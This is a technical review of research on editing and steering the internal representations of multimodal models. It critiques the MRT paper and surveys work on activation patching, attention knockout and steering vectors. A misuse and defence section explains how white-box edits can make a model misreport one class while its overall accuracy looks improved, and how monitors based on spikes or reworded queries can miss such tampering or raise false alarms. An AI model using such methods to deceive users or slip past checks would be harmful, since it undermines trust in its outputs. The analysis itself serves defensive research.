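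The "misalignment" results have a similar problem, though the paper leaves the exact set-up unclear. A yes-or-no template can't by itself make a model label a cat as a dog. Perhaps the question about a cat photograph names "dog" and the trained answer is "Yes". The trained answer to every question is then "Yes", so a model that always outputs "Yes" succeeds completely. Or perhaps the model outputs a class name. It could then learn to output "dog" when the question contains "cat", and otherwise to repeat the class name in the question. The model would need the picture only if some questions also named the wrong class for the other photographs, and the paper describes no such questions.

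### Earlier evidence of the same problem

Researchers who test models on questions about images have encountered this shortcut for a decade. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that, for questions beginning "Do you see a" in a widely used collection, answering "yes" without looking at the picture gave an accuracy of 87%. People had written the questions while looking at the pictures, so they tended to ask about things that were there. MRT's template is the extreme case of this imbalance, since "Yes" would always be correct with the original labels.

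Goyal and colleagues dealt with the problem by pairing each question with a second, similar picture that changed the answer. A model that receives only the question gives the same answer for both pictures, so it must get one of them wrong. On the new pairs, the accuracy of an existing question-only model fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. The accuracy of the strongest existing model that was also given the pictures fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, so it too had been relying partly on the wording.

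Much newer models still benefit from such regularities. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested three recent open LMMs, including Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, on spatial tasks with all the images removed. Many of the scores that held up came from models giving the same answer every time, which happened to match a common label.

The "Not sure" experiment resembles tests of whether LMMs can recognise unanswerable questions. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) trained simple classifiers to pick out the unanswerable questions in several of these tests. In one, a classifier that used only the question's text separated answerable from unanswerable questions perfectly, because the test's makers had produced the unanswerable ones by removing answer options or using standard wording. MRT's editors have an equally easy cue, because every question that should receive "Not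 sure" contains the chosen attribute at the same position.

Hiding the photographs from the unedited model would not rule out a shortcut, because the model may learn the shortcut during training. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions made with the same templates as a test of spatial reasoning in videos. The model's score on the test rose by 20.4 points when it could see the videos and by 18.8 points when it could not.

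They also compared two tests on which a text-only model, before any training, scored about the same, close to guessing. Training it on part of each test's questions and answers raised its score on the remaining questions by 13.6 points for one test and 5.4 for the other. A low score before training therefore doesn't show that a test is free of patterns a text-only model could learn. For MRT, the equivalent check would be to train the editors on the altered labels with every photograph replaced by a blank image. If control still reached 100%, the original result would be no evidence that the editors had changed how the model understood the picture.

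### How to separate the explanations

The most direct test is to ask about classes that the photograph does not show. The table below gives the expected answers for each of three ways the edit might work, with cats as the target and the model's ordinary mistakes left out.

| Photograph | Class named in the question | Correct answer | Edit follows the word alone | Edit hides cats in the image | Edit reverses any answer about "cat" |
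|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ship | ship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ship | cat | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ship | dog | No | Yes | No | No |

The paper describes only questions like those in the first two rows, where all three kinds of edit give the same answers. Asking whether a ship is a cat would reveal an edit that reverses the model's judgement, because the model would wrongly say "Yes", and asking whether a ship is a dog would reveal an edit that follows the word alone. Someone with the existing editors could run these extra questions without any new training.

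Testing the editors separately would show which of them matter. LLaVA's vision encoder and projector process the image without access to the question, so editors placed there can't depend on the word "cat". If they achieved the same control without the text editor, they would have to detect cats, or at least something that cat photographs have in common. If the text editor achieved it alone, the image edits would be unnecessary. It would be best to train each editor alone as well as to switch off the others after joint training, because editors trained together may depend on one another.

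*Re-Imagining Multimodal Instruction Tuning* does not report results for mismatched questions in this experiment, or test the image and text editors separately. The image editors helped in tuning, so they could plausibly contribute here too, but during tuning they worked at many layers and learned from truthful labels.

A further control would be to edit patches of background instead of the object. If the model's answers changed just as reliably, the choice of patches would not explain the result. CIFAR-10 is poorly suited to this control because its images contain so little background. Larger photographs with several objects would work better, and would also allow a harder test, in which the model must deny that there is a cat on a sofa while still describing the sofa and the dog next to it.

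### How much control the editors give

The MRT paper presents its method as the first attempt at "token-wise control" of LMMs through representation editing. The phrase accurately describes where the edits happen, since they apply to selected visual tokens and one text token and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The experiment does not establish the stronger claim that someone can pick a token, change what it means to the model, and get the matching change in the answer.

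Labelled examples determine what each edit does. To make the model deny cats, the developer needs photographs of cats marked "No" and photographs of other things marked "Yes". To make it deny frogs, the developer has to train another set of editors. With a steering vector, the developer can at least try a different strength or the opposite sign without further training.

The text editor also depends on the question template because it acts on a fixed position. An extra word near the start of the question would shift the class name away from that position, and a longer class name might occupy more than one token. The rephraser reduces the problem of shifted positions for the phrasings it handles, but real users can type anything, including a question about two objects. Someone also has to locate the object's patches in every new photograph before the image-side editors can run.

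The answers are also very short ("Yes", "No" and "Not sure"), so they would reveal few side effects. The experiment doesn't show whether the edited model, if it had to describe a cat photograph in a paragraph, would mention the cat anyway, name another animal, or produce something incoherent.

According to the paper, existing methods would struggle to match this degree of control, but the control experiment doesn't test any of them. The task is so simple that LoRA or ordinary fine-tuning on the same altered labels might do just as well. Even a line of code that prints "No" if the question contains "cat" and "Yes" otherwise would also score 100% and 0% on the denial test as described.

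The MRT paper also argues that one can interpret individual representations in isolation, even in an LMM. A successful edit is useful evidence for this only if the experimenter knows what the edit changed. The published results are equally consistent with the model no longer seeing a cat and with the model answering No to the word "cat". The paper acknowledges part of this gap, saying that real interpretability would require spelling out the causal structure behind the edits, which it leaves to future work.

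### Misuse and defence

The MRT paper also warns that an attacker could use the method to spread misinformation by altering how a model interprets an image. It adds that editing text tokens for sensitive attributes could lead to harmful or discriminatory outputs, or amplify existing biases. The paper suggests that LMMs may be vulnerable to disruption because changing a few tokens can easily change their answers, but says this needs further study.

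The experiment gives some support to the warning about misinformation, since it shows that someone with altered labels and white-box access, both to train the editors and to run them, can make an LMM give false answers about a chosen class. Someone with that much control could also fine-tune the model or rewrite its answers, so the experiment doesn't give outsiders a way to attack it. The experiment doesn't test the warning about bias, because none of the edited words referred to a sensitive attribute.

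The edit could be hard to notice because it makes the model wrong about only one class. Before editing, the model answered correctly for about 80% of CIFAR-10 photographs. If it were always wrong about one class and always right about the other nine, its accuracy would rise to about 90%. An operator who checked only overall accuracy, using the same template, would conclude that the model had improved.

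The paper suggests that developers could monitor a model's outputs and representations for signs of bias and correct what they find. They could also document any deliberate edits and disclose the biases these introduce, which would help users of an honest developer's model but would not stop an attacker. For misinformation, the paper recommends testing whether the model recognises objects consistently across queries. It tests none of these measures. It also suggests that MRT could help researchers develop white-box attacks and defences for LMMs, but it builds no defence.

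The proposed consistency check is promising, provided that the queries name different objects. Only rewording the question might miss the edit, since a rephraser can restore the expected template. If the edit follows the word alone, the model would answer yes when asked in turn whether the same photograph shows a ship, a dog and a truck.

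## Why changing one token works in some models and not in others

MRT's control experiment edited an object's patches together with one word of the question, so it can't show how small an edit would have been enough. The size of the edit needed depends on how a model passes information from the picture to the text. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra and colleagues replaced a single token in Chameleon and Emu3, two native multimodal models, and this changed the animal named in the models' answers. The same replacement had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision, an adapter-based model.

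The token being changed is the end-of-image token, a marker between the picture and the text. It doesn't correspond to any part of the picture, but it comes after every part, so it can collect information from the whole image. Every model in the study has such a marker, so its position alone can't explain why changing it works in some models and not in others.

### How text tokens read an image

At each layer, a text token gives every earlier position, and itself, an attention weight. The weights add up to one. Each position j also supplies a value vector v, computed from its representation, and the text token i receives the weighted sum

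output(i) = Σ A(i, j) · v(j)

where A(i, j) is the weight that i gives to j. A token therefore contributes its weight multiplied by its value. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and values (single numbers here, for simplicity) of 0.01, 2 and 1. They contribute 0.008, 0.30 and 0.05. The token with 80% of the attention contributes the least.

Researchers test whether a path matters by blocking it, which means forcing its weight to zero. This technique is called attention knockout. In the usual version, the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to one. Blocking the first token in the example raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25, and the output rises from 0.358 to 1.75. Blocking a token can therefore disturb a model even if the token carried almost no information.

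### Three tests of one token

Serra and colleagues first measured how attention from text tokens was split between the image tokens and the end-of-image token, leaving out attention to anything else. They used 10,000 photographs of animals from 100 classes, each followed by the words "This animal is a". In Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image token received 40% to 50% of this attention between layers 2 and 6, and its share stayed above 15% to 20% in the second half of the network. In Emu3, it received more than 30% after layer 10. In LLaVA-OneVision, it received 10% to 20% up to layer 13 and less after that, and the image tokens received the rest.

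Selecting tokens by attention alone would have produced other candidates too. In Chameleon-7B, the last image token receives 66% to 86% of the attention in the middle and final layers, and the 32nd image token also stands out in layers 5 to 10. In Emu3, a few tokens that give the image's size receive 10% to 40% in many layers.

The next test measured which tokens contain information about what a photograph shows. For each photograph, the researchers took the vector at one token and layer and found the 30 photographs with the most similar vectors. The score is the fraction of those 30 that showed the same kind of animal, which would be about 0.01 by chance. The end-of-image token scored above 0.4 in Chameleon-7B and above 0.25 in Emu3, while Chameleon's 32nd image token, its last image token and Emu3's size tokens stayed near zero. The ordinary image tokens of both native models contained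 information about the animal in early layers but gradually lost it after layer 10. In LLaVA-OneVision, by contrast, the image tokens stayed above 0.4, and the end-of-image token fell from about 0.2 to below 0.1.

Finally, the researchers blocked the text tokens from attending to either the end-of-image token or all the image tokens before it. The table shows accuracy on VQAv2 (the question set that Goyal and colleagues balanced with paired pictures) and a score that compares captions with human-written ones.

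| Model | VQAv2, nothing blocked | VQAv2, end token blocked | VQAv2, image tokens blocked | Captions, nothing blocked | Captions, end token blocked | Captions, image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
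| Janus-1.3B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| VILA-U | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

In Chameleon-7B, blocking the end-of-image token does more damage than blocking all the image tokens, because the end-of-image token already holds a summary of the image. Chameleon-34B depends on this token at least as heavily for captions, where blocking it cut the score from 0.47 to 0.01. Emu3 is a weaker case. The paper states that both native models are hurt more by blocking the end-of-image token than by blocking the image tokens, but the reverse is true for Emu3 on VQAv2. The Emu3 tested was also a version that the researchers fine-tuned themselves, because the released versions specialise in either generating or understanding images.

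The captions are probably better evidence than VQAv2, since a model can often guess a short answer from the question alone. That may be how Pixtral and VILA-U keep scores near 0.4 without the image tokens. LLaVA-OneVision's 0.00 is lower than guessing should give, which suggests that the blocked model no longer produced usable answers.

The results also don't fully support the paper's conclusion that none of the other special tokens matters much. Blocking Chameleon-7B's 32nd image token changes nothing, as expected. But blocking the last image token lowers VQAv2 accuracy to 0.42 and the caption score to 0.32, almost as much as blocking the entire image does, even though this token's vector contains almost no information about the animal. Perhaps blocking it lowers the scores by disturbing the other attention weights, as in the example above. In Chameleon-34B, blocking the last image token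 makes almost no difference.

### Replacing the token

Blocking a token can show that a model needs it, but not that someone can use it to control the answer. Serra and colleagues tested for such control with activation patching. They chose 20 kinds of animal in 10 pairs, such as bee-eater and cheetah, with 100 photographs of each kind. While the model processed a bee-eater photograph, they replaced the end-of-image representation at one layer with the one from a cheetah photograph, then examined the model's next word.

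The replacement made the new animal more probable than the original in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3. In LLaVA-OneVision, the original animal remained more probable.

The researchers also compared the edited run's word probabilities with those from the unedited cheetah run, by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each word and adding them up. If the cheetah run gives "cheetah" 0.7 and "cat" 0.3, and the edited run gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the similarity is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. The similarity peaked at 0.86 in both sizes of Chameleon and at 0.70 in Emu3. It rose sharply only when the replacement came after roughly the first 30% of the layers. An earlier replacement probably fails because the end-of-image token keeps collecting information from the original picture, which overwrites the inserted vector.

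This is much better evidence of control than MRT's experiment. The text was identical in every run, so the model couldn't have taken the new animal from the question. But the edit replaces the summary of the whole picture, and the test covers only the main animal, so the result doesn't show that someone could change one object in a crowded scene without changing the others. The 90% figure also compares only two animals, so the new one may not have been the model's top answer. The edit requires white-box access to the running model and a second photograph to supply the replacement.

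### Why only some models have a narrow gate

Serra and colleagues suggest that three features of Chameleon and Emu3 together produce the gate. Both models are trained to generate images as well as text, which encourages separate representations of the two. They are trained from scratch, so they don't inherit a vector space organised around text. Their image encoders also capture local visual detail rather than objects, which makes image tokens very different from words. A single token that gathers the meaning of the picture would help to connect the two.

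Janus and VILA-U, which both start from a language model already trained on text, can generate images but have no narrow gate. The ability to generate images is therefore not enough to produce one. The other two explanations are hard to separate because Chameleon and Emu3 were both trained from scratch and use the same type of encoder. A model trained from scratch with an encoder that recognises objects would help separate them, but the study includes none. Most LMMs in use probably lack a narrow gate, since separate vision encoders still dominate.

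Fine-tuning can reduce a model's dependence on the gate, so the gate isn't a permanent part of the architecture. The researchers fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while preventing the text from attending to the end-of-image token, which forced the models to pass visual information through other tokens. During training, their captioning and VQAv2 scores with the token blocked rose close to their scores without the block, which hardly changed. Fine-tuning without the block left the models as dependent on the token as before.

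The paper presents this masked fine-tuning as a way to make the models more robust, because manipulating a single token could otherwise strongly influence the output. But it tests removing the token, not replacing it with a false one. Once the block is off, the text can attend to the token again, and a false vector there might still mislead the model. A developer could avoid this by keeping the block on in normal use. With a single picture followed by text, nothing written to the end-of-image token could then reach the answer, and the retrained model would lose little accuracy.

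### Where adapter-based models keep an object

The failed replacement in LLaVA-OneVision shows that its end-of-image token is the wrong one to edit, but an editor may not need to change the whole picture. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) found that in LLaVA-1.5, information about an object is mostly in the visual tokens for the part of the picture where the object appears.

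The researchers replaced selected visual tokens, just before the language model, with an average token computed from 50,000 other images. The objects covered 2% to 4% of the picture. To exclude objects that the model could guess from the surroundings, they kept only pictures in which it recognised the object normally but not when noise covered it. The table gives the share of correct answers that the replacement made wrong. The last column covers questions such as "What is on the bed?"

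| Tokens replaced | Average number | Describing the image | "Is there a ...?" | Question about the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| The object's and their neighbours | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| The same, one ring wider | 60 | 76.9% | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| Rated most important by an attribution method | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Random | 40 | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
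| Random | 250 | 24.4% | 0.0% | 16.7% |

Thirty-three tokens are about 6% of the 576 that LLaVA-1.5 uses for an image. Neighbouring tokens matter because the vision encoder mixes information between patches. By contrast, replacing a few background tokens whose vectors are unusually long made at most about 5% of the answers wrong. Some researchers had expected these tokens to hold a summary of the image.

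These results make MRT's choice of the object's patches reasonable, but they don't show that a model can withstand every random edit. Replacing a token with an average token is a mild edit, and an attacker who tampers with a random 10% of the tokens could insert something far more disruptive.

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) repeated the replacement in a newer model, InternVL3.5-8B, and got similar results. Replacing an object's tokens reduced the share of objects the model listed correctly from 83.3% to 33.2%. Replacing a similar proportion of random tokens barely changed that share, which was 83.1%.

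They also made objects appear larger by copying randomly chosen tokens from inside an object into the positions around it. The box that the model drew around the object grew to match. Shuffling the tokens inside the object had almost no effect on whether the models recognised it. The shuffle also had little effect on the boxes that LLaVA-1.5 drew, but it cut InternVL3.5's score for drawing boxes from 72.6% to 37.7%. The paper's conclusion that the arrangement of an object's tokens is largely irrelevant to its box is therefore too strong for InternVL3.5.

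A model can still answer some questions about an object after the object's tokens are replaced. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, replaced the tokens of one of two objects and asked how the two were positioned. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the score for drawing a box around the altered object fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but accuracy on questions such as whether it was left or right of the other object fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. When the neighbouring tokens were replaced too, accuracy fell to 89.7%. The surroundings evidently contain enough information to locate the object roughly. The paper reports similar stability in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but that model scored 24.8% on these four-way questions before any edit, about what guessing would give, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

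### Two routes to the answer

An edit to the visual tokens affects the answer only if the edited information reaches the position where the model generates the answer. That position can attend to the visual tokens directly, or it can get the information from question tokens that have already attended to them.

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found that image information in LLaVA-1.5-13B reaches the last position mostly indirectly, through the question tokens. They blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured the probability of the correct answer. Stopping the question tokens from attending to the image cut this probability by about 60% in the first few layers. A second drop, of about 21% on four of the six question types, came around layer 10. The early drop depended mainly on the background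 patches, and the later one on the patches showing the objects relevant to the question. Stopping the last position from attending to the question in the middle layers cut the probability by up to about 30%. Stopping it from attending to the image had little effect.

Neo and colleagues found more evidence of the direct route. When they blocked the path from the object's tokens and their neighbours to the last position at every layer, LLaVA-1.5 answered about a third fewer questions correctly.

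*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) largely explains the disagreement by showing that the route visual information takes depends on the task. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL-4B pairs of pictures with the same question but different answers. While the model processed one picture, they replaced the representations of the question tokens at every layer with those from its run on the other picture. If the question tokens carry the visual information, the answer should then fit the other picture.

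| Task | Answers that followed the replaced question tokens: drawn shapes | The same, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Position of an object in the picture | 0.0% | 89.9% |

So an editor who wants the model to name a different object should change the image tokens, while one who wants to reverse "left" and "right" can change the question tokens. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the question tokens carried information about the object's name too. Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *From Vision to Language* that two LMMs choosing between descriptions of a video took in most of the visual information while processing the answer options, and that the nouns played an important part.

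A small drop in accuracy after blocking a path doesn't prove that the model doesn't normally use that path, because the information may reach the answer another way. When Salazar and colleagues cut the direct route, the model switched to the question tokens and still answered correctly. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes how punctuation between the question and the answer can relay the question's content after researchers cut the direct connection. These results are a good reason to give more weight to replacement tests.

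Longer answers draw on the image both directly and through the question tokens. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked the 76-billion-parameter InternVL2 to describe pictures while they blocked some tokens from attending to the image. They scored how well the objects in each description matched those in the model's normal description, from 0 to 1. When they blocked the generated tokens, the score was 0.4. The description still included the main objects, because the tokens of "describe the image" had absorbed a summary, but it missed details such as a bagel or a tube of toothpaste. When they blocked the question tokens, the score was zero and the output was an apology for being unable to describe images, possibly because the model had not detected a picture at all.

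They also let the model answer new questions using only the tokens of that first instruction and the 5% of image tokens that had received the most attention. Average accuracy on ten kinds of yes-or-no question fell only from 84.8% to 81.5%, but to 61.0% with the instruction's tokens alone. So a few tokens can be enough to answer a question, but only after the model has processed the whole image, by which point the discarded tokens have already passed on some of their information.

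### Attention sinks and extreme activations

Chameleon's 32nd image token has counterparts in adapter-based models. Researchers call a token an attention sink if it attracts a lot of attention but contributes little. According to *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026), sinks in the background of a picture receive a large share of models' attention to images. *VisiPruner* (2025) found that these tokens have unusually small value vectors, like the 0.01 in the example above. In one case, after the visual sinks were removed, about 95% of their attention moved to similar tokens in the system prompt, the fixed instructions that come before the user's input. Attention weights must add up to one, so sinks may simply absorb attention that isn't needed elsewhere.

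Sinks often contain a few extremely large values. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that irrelevant but heavily attended visual tokens have extreme values in the same vector entries as the beginning-of-sequence token, the typical sink in text-only models. Although these massive activations, or spikes, are so large, changing them usually has little effect on short answers.

Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Spike*, examined 25 adapter-based models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. They counted a value as a spike if its magnitude was at least 100 and at least 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. Ten models produced spikes in image tokens, on 1.7% to 100% of the pictures, and the other fifteen produced none.

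With white-box access, the researchers could create or remove spikes in nine of the ten spiking models by changing each colour value in a picture by at most one step out of 255. In one example, the largest value in InternVL3.5-14B rose from 204 to 19,628 times the median, but the model still answered "cheese". Across attacks, yes-or-no answers stayed the same in 93% to 100% of attempts. Open-ended answers were somewhat less stable, with VQAv2 accuracy moving by 0.6 to 4.9 percentage points.

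The results show that a large internal change is poor evidence of a successful attack. The models might still be vulnerable to an image designed to change their answers, because this attack tried only to change the spikes. Ordinary image damage also changes the spikes. In 12,000 trials with six kinds of damage, such as noise and changes in brightness, new spikes appeared 3,152 times and existing ones disappeared 476 times. A monitor that flagged every new spike would therefore often raise false alarms on damaged images.

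The same paper proposes an edit that stops spikes from forming. In each spiking model, one particular layer creates the spike when an image token points far enough along a certain direction t. The edit removes this direction from every image token:

x′ = x − (t · x) t

This is the projection used to remove a concept, and it needs no division because t has length one. The edit changes only the input to the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The original x continues unchanged in the residual stream. A developer needs the weights to compute t, and must apply the edit to every picture while the model runs.

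On undamaged pictures, the edit eliminated spikes in six of the ten models and made them 45% to 81% less frequent in the other four. Removing a random direction had no effect on the spikes. In eight models, 1,599 of 1,600 yes-or-no answers stayed the same.

Molmo2-8B and Pixtral-12B, which spike on nearly every picture, were the exceptions. The edit left only 53% of Molmo2's captions and 13% of Pixtral's unchanged, compared with 88% and 63% when a random direction was removed. Pixtral's caption score nevertheless rose by 0.158. In these two models, the spikes or something else along the same direction influence the wording, though Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether they are useful.

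## Adding a direction to change what the model reports seeing

A steering vector adds to a representation instead of overwriting it as activation patching does, so the model's answer can mix the real picture with the added concept. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) steered LLaVA-NeXT 7B, an adapter-based model, towards "pizza" while it processed a photograph of hay bales on a farm, and the model described a picnic.

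### How the hay bales became a picnic

Rajaram and colleagues computed the directions from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They picked pairs of classes at random. For each photograph, they averaged the representations of all the visual tokens at one layer of the language model. The steering vector v is the mean for the target class minus the mean for the original class. While the model processed a photograph of the original class, they added αv to every visual token at that layer, but not to the text tokens.

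Adding the same vector to every token preserves the differences between tokens, because (h₁ + αv) − (h₂ + αv) = h₁ − h₂. The sky and the field therefore remain as distinct at that layer as they were before the edit, which may be why the outdoor setting remained in the description.

The paper's other examples show similar mixtures at moderate strength. Two lions steered towards "backpack" were described as two people in lion costumes and then, with a stronger push, as two people wearing backpacks. A live chicken steered towards "pizza" was described first as a roast chicken and then as a pizza. The target doesn't always appear. A basketball player steered towards "lemon" was first described as holding a yellow fruit, but at the highest strength only as wearing a bright yellow top, so the lemon vector evidently contains a good deal of "yellow".

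The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to see what the vectors contain. This network rewrites a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A combination of twenty of these directions steered the model about as well as the full vector. Directions with positive weights responded to pictures of the target class, and those with negative weights responded to pictures of the original class.

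Steering worked best in the early to middle layers. Rajaram and colleagues think this is because the text tokens already contain the relevant information from the picture by the later layers. As evidence, they report that setting all the visual tokens to zero at any single layer after layer 12 hardly affected how coherent the descriptions were. But a coherent description can still be wrong, so this test doesn't show that the model had finished using the picture.

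### Strength against coherence

For the main evaluation, the researchers asked the steered model questions such as what the picture shows, how large its subject usually is and where it is found. GPT-4o mini rated each answer for steering (how well it fits the target class) and for coherence. If the target class were pizza, a flawless description of a pizza would get full marks on both, and an empty answer would get the lowest mark for coherence. Human raters largely agreed with both scores.

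A larger α raises the steering score until the language starts to break down, so Rajaram and colleagues compare layers by the best coherence each achieves at a given level of steering. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in three models that generate both text and images (UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid). They steered the models along eight concepts, such as sad to happy. A judge model compared each steered output with an unsteered one and had to pick which showed more of the concept.

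| Output | Share of the tested strength range | Success in showing the concept | Quality compared with unsteered output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.4 | At its peak | About 75% |
| Images | 0.6 | Over 90% of its maximum | About 90% |

Beyond 0.4, the fluency of the text collapsed. Even the best steering of text reduced its fluency by a quarter, while images could be steered further before the output degraded. Each range ends just past the point where outputs break down, so 0.4 for text and 0.6 for images are not comparable steering strengths.

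Coherence also measures only one kind of damage. The description of the picnic should get a high coherence score because it is fluent, even though the photograph shows no picnic. Checking whether the answers are still true requires a separate test.

### Is it the direction or the disturbance?

Adding any large enough vector might change a model's answer, whatever the vector's direction, so the usual check is to add a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this check for vectors representing anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*

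To make a vector for an emotion, they averaged the visual tokens over many photographs of faces showing that emotion and subtracted the average over all six emotions. They then removed directions along which neutral faces also vary and scaled the result to length one. To steer the model, they added the vector to every visual token at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, after multiplying it by half the average length of the model's representations at that layer. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the added emotion and of the other five, for faces from AffectNet, a collection of real photographs.

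| Model | Emotion vector: added emotion | Emotion vector: other five | Random vector: chosen emotion | Random vector: other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +4.96 | −1.43 | +0.19 | +0.24 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | +2.19 | −0.52 | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| Ministral-3-8B | +1.29 | −0.19 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

With natural logarithms, a log-probability increase of 4.96 multiplies the probability by about 140, and an increase of 0.19 multiplies it by about 1.2. Subtracting the emotion vector reversed the pattern, but subtracting the random vector did not, so the effect depends on the vector's direction, not just its size.

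Xing and colleagues also tried vectors of the same length exactly perpendicular to the emotion vectors. In Qwen3-VL, no random or perpendicular vector changed either average by more than 0.31. The perpendicular vectors add little evidence beyond the random ones, because a random vector is already nearly perpendicular to any given direction. In 4,096 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

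A random vector is also a weak baseline. A model may be insensitive to most directions, so outperforming a random vector doesn't show that a steering vector affects only the intended concept. Asking the model about other concepts tests this better. In Xing and colleagues' experiment, steering changed 47% of Qwen3-VL's answers about the person's emotion and 2% of its answers about the person's gender.

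But the edit also changed answers to other questions. Adding anger or fear made the model more likely to call a picture dangerous. On AffectNet, steering raised the added emotion's log-probability by 2.37 when the question was about the person shown, by 1.61 when it was about the AI assistant, and by 1.63 when it was about somebody not in the picture. The vector must therefore do more than change how the model interprets a face. Adding it to the tokens just before the answer worked almost as well as adding it to the picture tokens (+4.73 against +4.96). A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the model processed the picture differently.

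Steering can also change an emotion's log-probability a lot without changing the answer, if that emotion started out very improbable. Steering Qwen3-VL towards disgust made it answer "disgust" for only 32 of 3,500 pictures. For the other emotions, the success rate was between 14% and 60%. The written explanations did not become repetitive, and in the published examples they cited visual cues for the false emotion, such as a "gentle smile" on a child whom the unsteered model had called uncomfortable or irritated.

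There is some evidence that the model normally uses these directions. When the researchers removed from the visual tokens all the directions that separate the six emotions, Qwen3-VL's accuracy at recognising emotions in AffectNet fell from 98.6% to 78.1%. When they removed the same number of random directions instead, accuracy was 99.0%. The model kept most of its accuracy without the emotion directions, so it must also have information about emotion elsewhere.

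### Vectors from fine-tuning and vectors from answers

A steering vector can also come from comparing a model with a fine-tuned copy of itself. In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaVA on captions that mention places, colours or sentiments. They then collected the representations behind a word such as "dog" in many captions and sorted them into 20 groups, which they call concepts. For a picture m, let a_m be its representation in the original model and b_m the one in the fine-tuned model. The shift vector for a group is

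Δ = mean(b_m − a_m)

over the pictures in the group. Adding Δ to the centre of the group in the original model should bring it close to the matching centre in the fine-tuned model.

To test this, the researchers converted the centres into lists of their most closely associated words. In most cases, the shifted centre shared more words with the fine-tuned model's centre than the unshifted one did. The method worked better when the individual pictures in a group had shifted in similar directions, because one vector can't summarise changes that point in different directions. The correlation between the similarity of the shifts and the method's success was 0.65 for colours, 0.58 for places and 0.45 for sentiments.

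This test compares internal vectors, not the model's answers. To change answers and captions, Khayatan and colleagues used a difference of means within a single, unmodified model, for example between questions it answered "no" and questions it answered "yes". The next table shows how three such vectors affected LLaVA-1.5 on about 5,000 VQAv2 questions. Accuracy is for the type of question each vector was meant to affect.

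| Intended change | Change in original answer | Change in target answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to "no" | −828 | +828 | 90.82% | 69.03% |
| "1" to "3" | −215 | +144 | 58.47% | 54.52% |
| "White" to "black" | −98 | +441 | 71.10% | 58.36% |

In the last row, the vector mainly makes the model answer "black" more often, rather than changing "white" answers to "black". The model gave 441 more "black" answers but only 98 fewer "white" ones, so at least 343 of the new "black" answers must have replaced something else.

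The place of the edit probably explains this. For these questions, Khayatan and colleagues found that steering worked best at the last layer, after which the model only has to convert a vector into scores for words. If the matrix W does this conversion, then, leaving aside a final rescaling,

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

The second term is the same for every picture and every question. The edit therefore raises the score of "black" by a fixed amount, which changes the answer wherever "black" was already a close competitor. It acts on what the model reports, after the model has finished processing the picture. This also explains why late steering worked here but was weak in *Line of Sight* and the emotion study. Those experiments edited only visual tokens, which have little influence on the answer by then, while Khayatan and colleagues also edited the text tokens.

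In LLaVA-1.5, the vectors had little effect on other types of question. But in Qwen2-VL, the "yes" to "no" vector reduced accuracy on questions about numbers from 77.31% to 58.37%, and on open questions from 74.67% to 40.83%. The number of yes-or-no answers rose from 1,861 to 3,034, so the model must have been answering yes or no to many questions that needed a different kind of answer.

Among about 3,000 captions, steering at layer 20 raised the number mentioning a colour from 1,309 to 2,561 and the number mentioning a place from 430 to 796. The sentiment vector raised its count only from 2 to 48. The counts come from keyword lists, so a poor caption can still be counted. When α went much above 1, caption quality dropped sharply, and the model sometimes only repeated one or two words from the target style.

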